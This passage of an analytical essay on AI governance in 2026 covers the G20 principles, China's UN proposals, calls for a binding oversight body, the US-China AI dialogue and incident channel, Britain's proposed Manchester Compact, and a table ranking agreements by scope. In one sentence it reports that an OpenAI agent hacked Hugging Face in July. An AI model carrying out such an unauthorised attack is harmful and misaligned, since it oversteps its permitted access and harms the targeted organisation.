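Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, wrote that the Trump administration and its allies were isolated in wanting AI to speed up without government ground rules. She noted that even Chinese president Xi Jinping's position contrasted with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is".

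Three weeks earlier, the United States had found more support at a meeting of ministers from the G20, a group of large economies. Meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September, the ministers adopted a joint statement and the *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*. The principles call on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", while allowing international discussions. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the ministers also preferred to apply each sector's existing rules rather than create new ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that all 20 countries agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

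If so, China accepted a text that leaves the rules to national governments while it was asking for a larger role for the United Nations. Germany and Canada accepted it too, and less than three weeks later they called for a global body to oversee AI. The principles allow international talks, so the two positions are formally compatible. But governments that endorse both so close together probably don't regard either as much of a constraint.

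### What China wants from the United Nations

China has supported oversight through the United Nations since October 2023, when it published its Global AI Governance Initiative. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai. Chinese officials want help for developing countries, an equal say for every state, and an end to export controls that keep AI technology from others. These aims reach scope 4 because they concern who benefits. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a growing gap between this approach and the American one.

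Critics think China is pursuing its own advantage. Developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, and China can win their support with training and cheap models. A UN agreement that condemned export controls would help Chinese companies buy the chips they lack. Meanwhile, a slow negotiation places no limits on Chinese developers.

In *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, says that China missed the industrial revolution, suffered more than a century of humiliation as a result, and has no intention of missing the AI revolution. A government with that view might welcome rules that spread AI but resist any limit on how fast it could advance.

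China's support can have value even if it comes from self-interest, which probably also led American industry to back the Montreal Protocol. An offer to give something up, such as by letting foreign inspectors into its data centres, would be better evidence of China's intentions, but its 2023 initiative doesn't include one.

### Calls for a binding authority

On 21 September 2026, more than 20 countries and the European Union called for binding government oversight of the most advanced models instead of self-regulation by companies. Garekar reports that Finland and Norway led the declaration and that Singapore joined it. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, notes that the United States did not take part and that the idea echoed Anthropic's proposal for a global AI body.

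Anthropic has a plausible reason to want rules that cover everyone, because a company that slows down alone may lose its customers. An established company can also benefit if rules are expensive for newcomers to follow. Whatever its motive, Anthropic cannot commit the American government to anything.

The signatories face a similar limit, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all American. They could still pressure those companies by making compliance a condition of selling AI in their markets, much as the United States does with foreign airlines. The European Union already has powers of this kind under its AI Act. Oversight of every advanced model would count as scope 3, unless the new body could act only against listed dangers.

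Five days later Balakrishnan proposed a more gradual approach. He told the General Assembly that governments should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Such a treaty would set out principles and create institutions first and leave detailed obligations for later. The Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked for a common legal framework.

Governments have started with framework conventions before, with very different results. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no limits on any chemical, but its members agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. The UN's 1992 climate convention also began with general commitments, and world emissions are much higher now. A framework convention gives governments a place to negotiate, but it doesn't supply substitutes for what they give up or a way to detect cheating, both of which helped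 with CFCs.

Balakrishnan said it was too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. He compared safeguards to brakes and traffic lights, which let people drive fast safely. He nevertheless named a broad range of dangers: loss of control over autonomous systems, misuse by people who want weapons of mass destruction, and widespread political and economic disruption. The first two belong to scope 2, but an authority that managed the third would move into scope 4.

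He also suggested an institution that would do for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do in their fields. A new AI organisation could probably start setting compatible standards, as the ITU does, much sooner than it could start detecting violations, as the IAEA must.

### The September agreement between Washington and Beijing

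Three days after Trump's speech rejecting international regulation, his government announced an AI agreement with China during Xi's state visit to Washington. The two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has told his officials to use "super intelligence" instead. The talks therefore concern AI in general, although the American name suggests machines far beyond human ability. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that it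 would take place in November.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese AI agent hacked an American power company, as an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July, officials in Washington would urgently want to know whether Beijing had ordered the attack. Like the 1963 hotline, the channel would let Beijing explain itself quickly, but it could not ensure that Washington believed the explanation.

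The terms lack detail, even for a hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, economic officials had discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, but the published commitment is only to "exchange views".

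China and the US also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthrough on the two countries' fundamental differences. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working groups and military contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders.

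### "Minimum guardrails" at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

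The Chinese account was different. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against safety risks and to keep AI under human control at all times, but it mentions neither guardrails nor military AI.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
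| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Guardrails | "At least minimum guardrails", undefined | No mention |
| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control |

Bessent described the military agreement in more than one way. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a major operation without involving a human.

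The first of these rules would cover a missile defence system that has seconds to choose its target, while the last might cover only the decision to begin an attack. "Involved" is also a weak word, since an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in ten minutes is involved in the decision even though a computer has effectively made it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

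Xi and President Biden made a clearer promise in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese summary of the meeting repeated the point. If Bessent's account is right, the two countries agreed in Shenzhen to extend that principle to conventional war. This would be notable because neither country endorsed a set of principles on military AI that 35 others accepted at a conference in Spain in February 2026.

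Neither promise provides for inspection, and it is hard to see how a rival could check who or what had made a decision inside a command centre. Both governments may still keep their promises while they fear mistakes by their own machines. They would be most tempted to break them if AI became reliable and waiting for a human meant losing the battle.

The rivalry over chips continued throughout. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved. Bessent said keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On the day of the summit, Trump said he opposed "strong regulations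 that seek to control and suppress SI" and would not allow them.

The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The Manchester Compact and OpenAI's proposal

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to reach a global agreement on human control of AI, called the Manchester Compact. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for the agreement on 30 November, warning that AI development was nearing a point where machines would build their successors with little human involvement. The day before, Britain's AI Security Institute had told him in a letter that nobody knew how to make sure a model always did what its developers intended. The institute also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

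Burnham wants world leaders to agree on four guardrails, including human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The aim of keeping control belongs to scope 2, but reports and checks that applied to every advanced model would belong to scope 3.

Governments have yet to negotiate important details. An independent check could mean that a company hires an auditor and publishes a summary, or that a public body can block a release. Human intervention could mean that developers must be able to shut down their own models, or that a foreign government can require a shutdown. The G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements, so each country would have to carry out the compact through its own laws.

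The British government will seek an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described in October a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

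In aviation and on the ozone layer, the United States had its own rules, which gave it a reason to press for common ones. Britain would be asking others to accept limits it has not yet imposed at home. It could answer that a national law would achieve little, since most leading developers are elsewhere. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead but needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, where either could block a consensus.

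Also on 30 November, OpenAI called for evolving limits on superintelligence. Unlike a fixed compute threshold, such limits could keep up with better training methods. But someone has to decide when to change them, and no international body now has that job. A body that could tighten the limits only in response to a listed danger would be working at scope 2. One that could set them wherever it thought best would control the pace of AI development, which is a scope 4 power. OpenAI also cannot settle on its own whether China would accept the same limits or who would check China's compliance.

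### Whether minimal agreements are better or only easier

The table classifies each step by the scope of its subject, even where it gives nobody any power.

| Step | Scope | Does it bind anyone? | Who would enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 2 | No | Nobody |
| Company commitments at Seoul (2024) | 2 | No | The companies themselves |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 3 | States that ratify it | National authorities |
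| Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons (2024) | 1 | No | Each government |
| Paris statement (2025) | 3 and 4 | No | Nobody |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | 3 and 4 | No | Nobody |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | 4 | No | Nobody |
| G20 principles (September 2026) | None, since they leave rules to states | No | Nobody |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | 1 and 2 | No | Each government |
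| "Minimum guardrails" (November 2026) | Undefined, probably 2 | No | Nobody |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | 1 | No | Each government |
| Finnish and Norwegian call for oversight (proposed) | 3 | It would | Undecided |
| Singapore's framework convention (proposed) | 3, perhaps 4 | States that ratify it | Undecided |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | 2 and 3 | Undecided | Probably national governments |
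| OpenAI's evolving limits (proposed) | 2 or 4 | Undecided | Undecided |

The Council of Europe convention, the only agreement here that creates legal duties, is broad. It covers ordinary uses of AI but leaves out the armed forces. Many governments have also signed broad declarations. Governments seem willing to accept commitments of any scope if these require little of them.

The United States and China, however, have made more progress on narrow subjects than on broad ones. Within one week, the Trump administration rejected international regulation and agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with China. An advocate of minimal oversight can reasonably take this as evidence that fear of accidents and war brings together governments that disagree on almost everything else about AI.

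The negotiating record is evidence that narrow agreements are easier to reach than broad ones. To show that they are also better, researchers would need to find that they prevent harm, or that they prevent more of it than a broader agreement with equally demanding terms. No one can make that comparison yet, because the incident channel is too new to have a track record and neither power has accepted a demanding agreement of any kind.

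The two presidents may also have found it easy to promise not to let AI decide when to start a war because neither seems to have wanted to do so. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in similar circumstances. Limits on training, or on AI that designs weapons, however, would affect things that both governments value.

Governments have also changed their positions quickly. Under Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe convention, and sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Under Trump, it refused to sign the Paris statement and voted against the UN's panel of experts. Britain also refused to sign the Paris statement, but proposed a global compact less than two years later. Governments' refusals in 2026 may therefore have depended more on who was in office than on any lasting national interest.

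Small agreements can lead to larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the partial test ban less than two months after they agreed on the hotline, although they had been negotiating over tests for years. Small agreements can also take the place of more demanding ones, if leaders point to an incident channel as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

The published terms from Washington and Shenzhen include no inspections. If the two governments let each other's inspectors count the chips in even a few data centres, they would be making a real sacrifice for a narrow aim, and researchers could begin to learn whether minimal oversight works between them.
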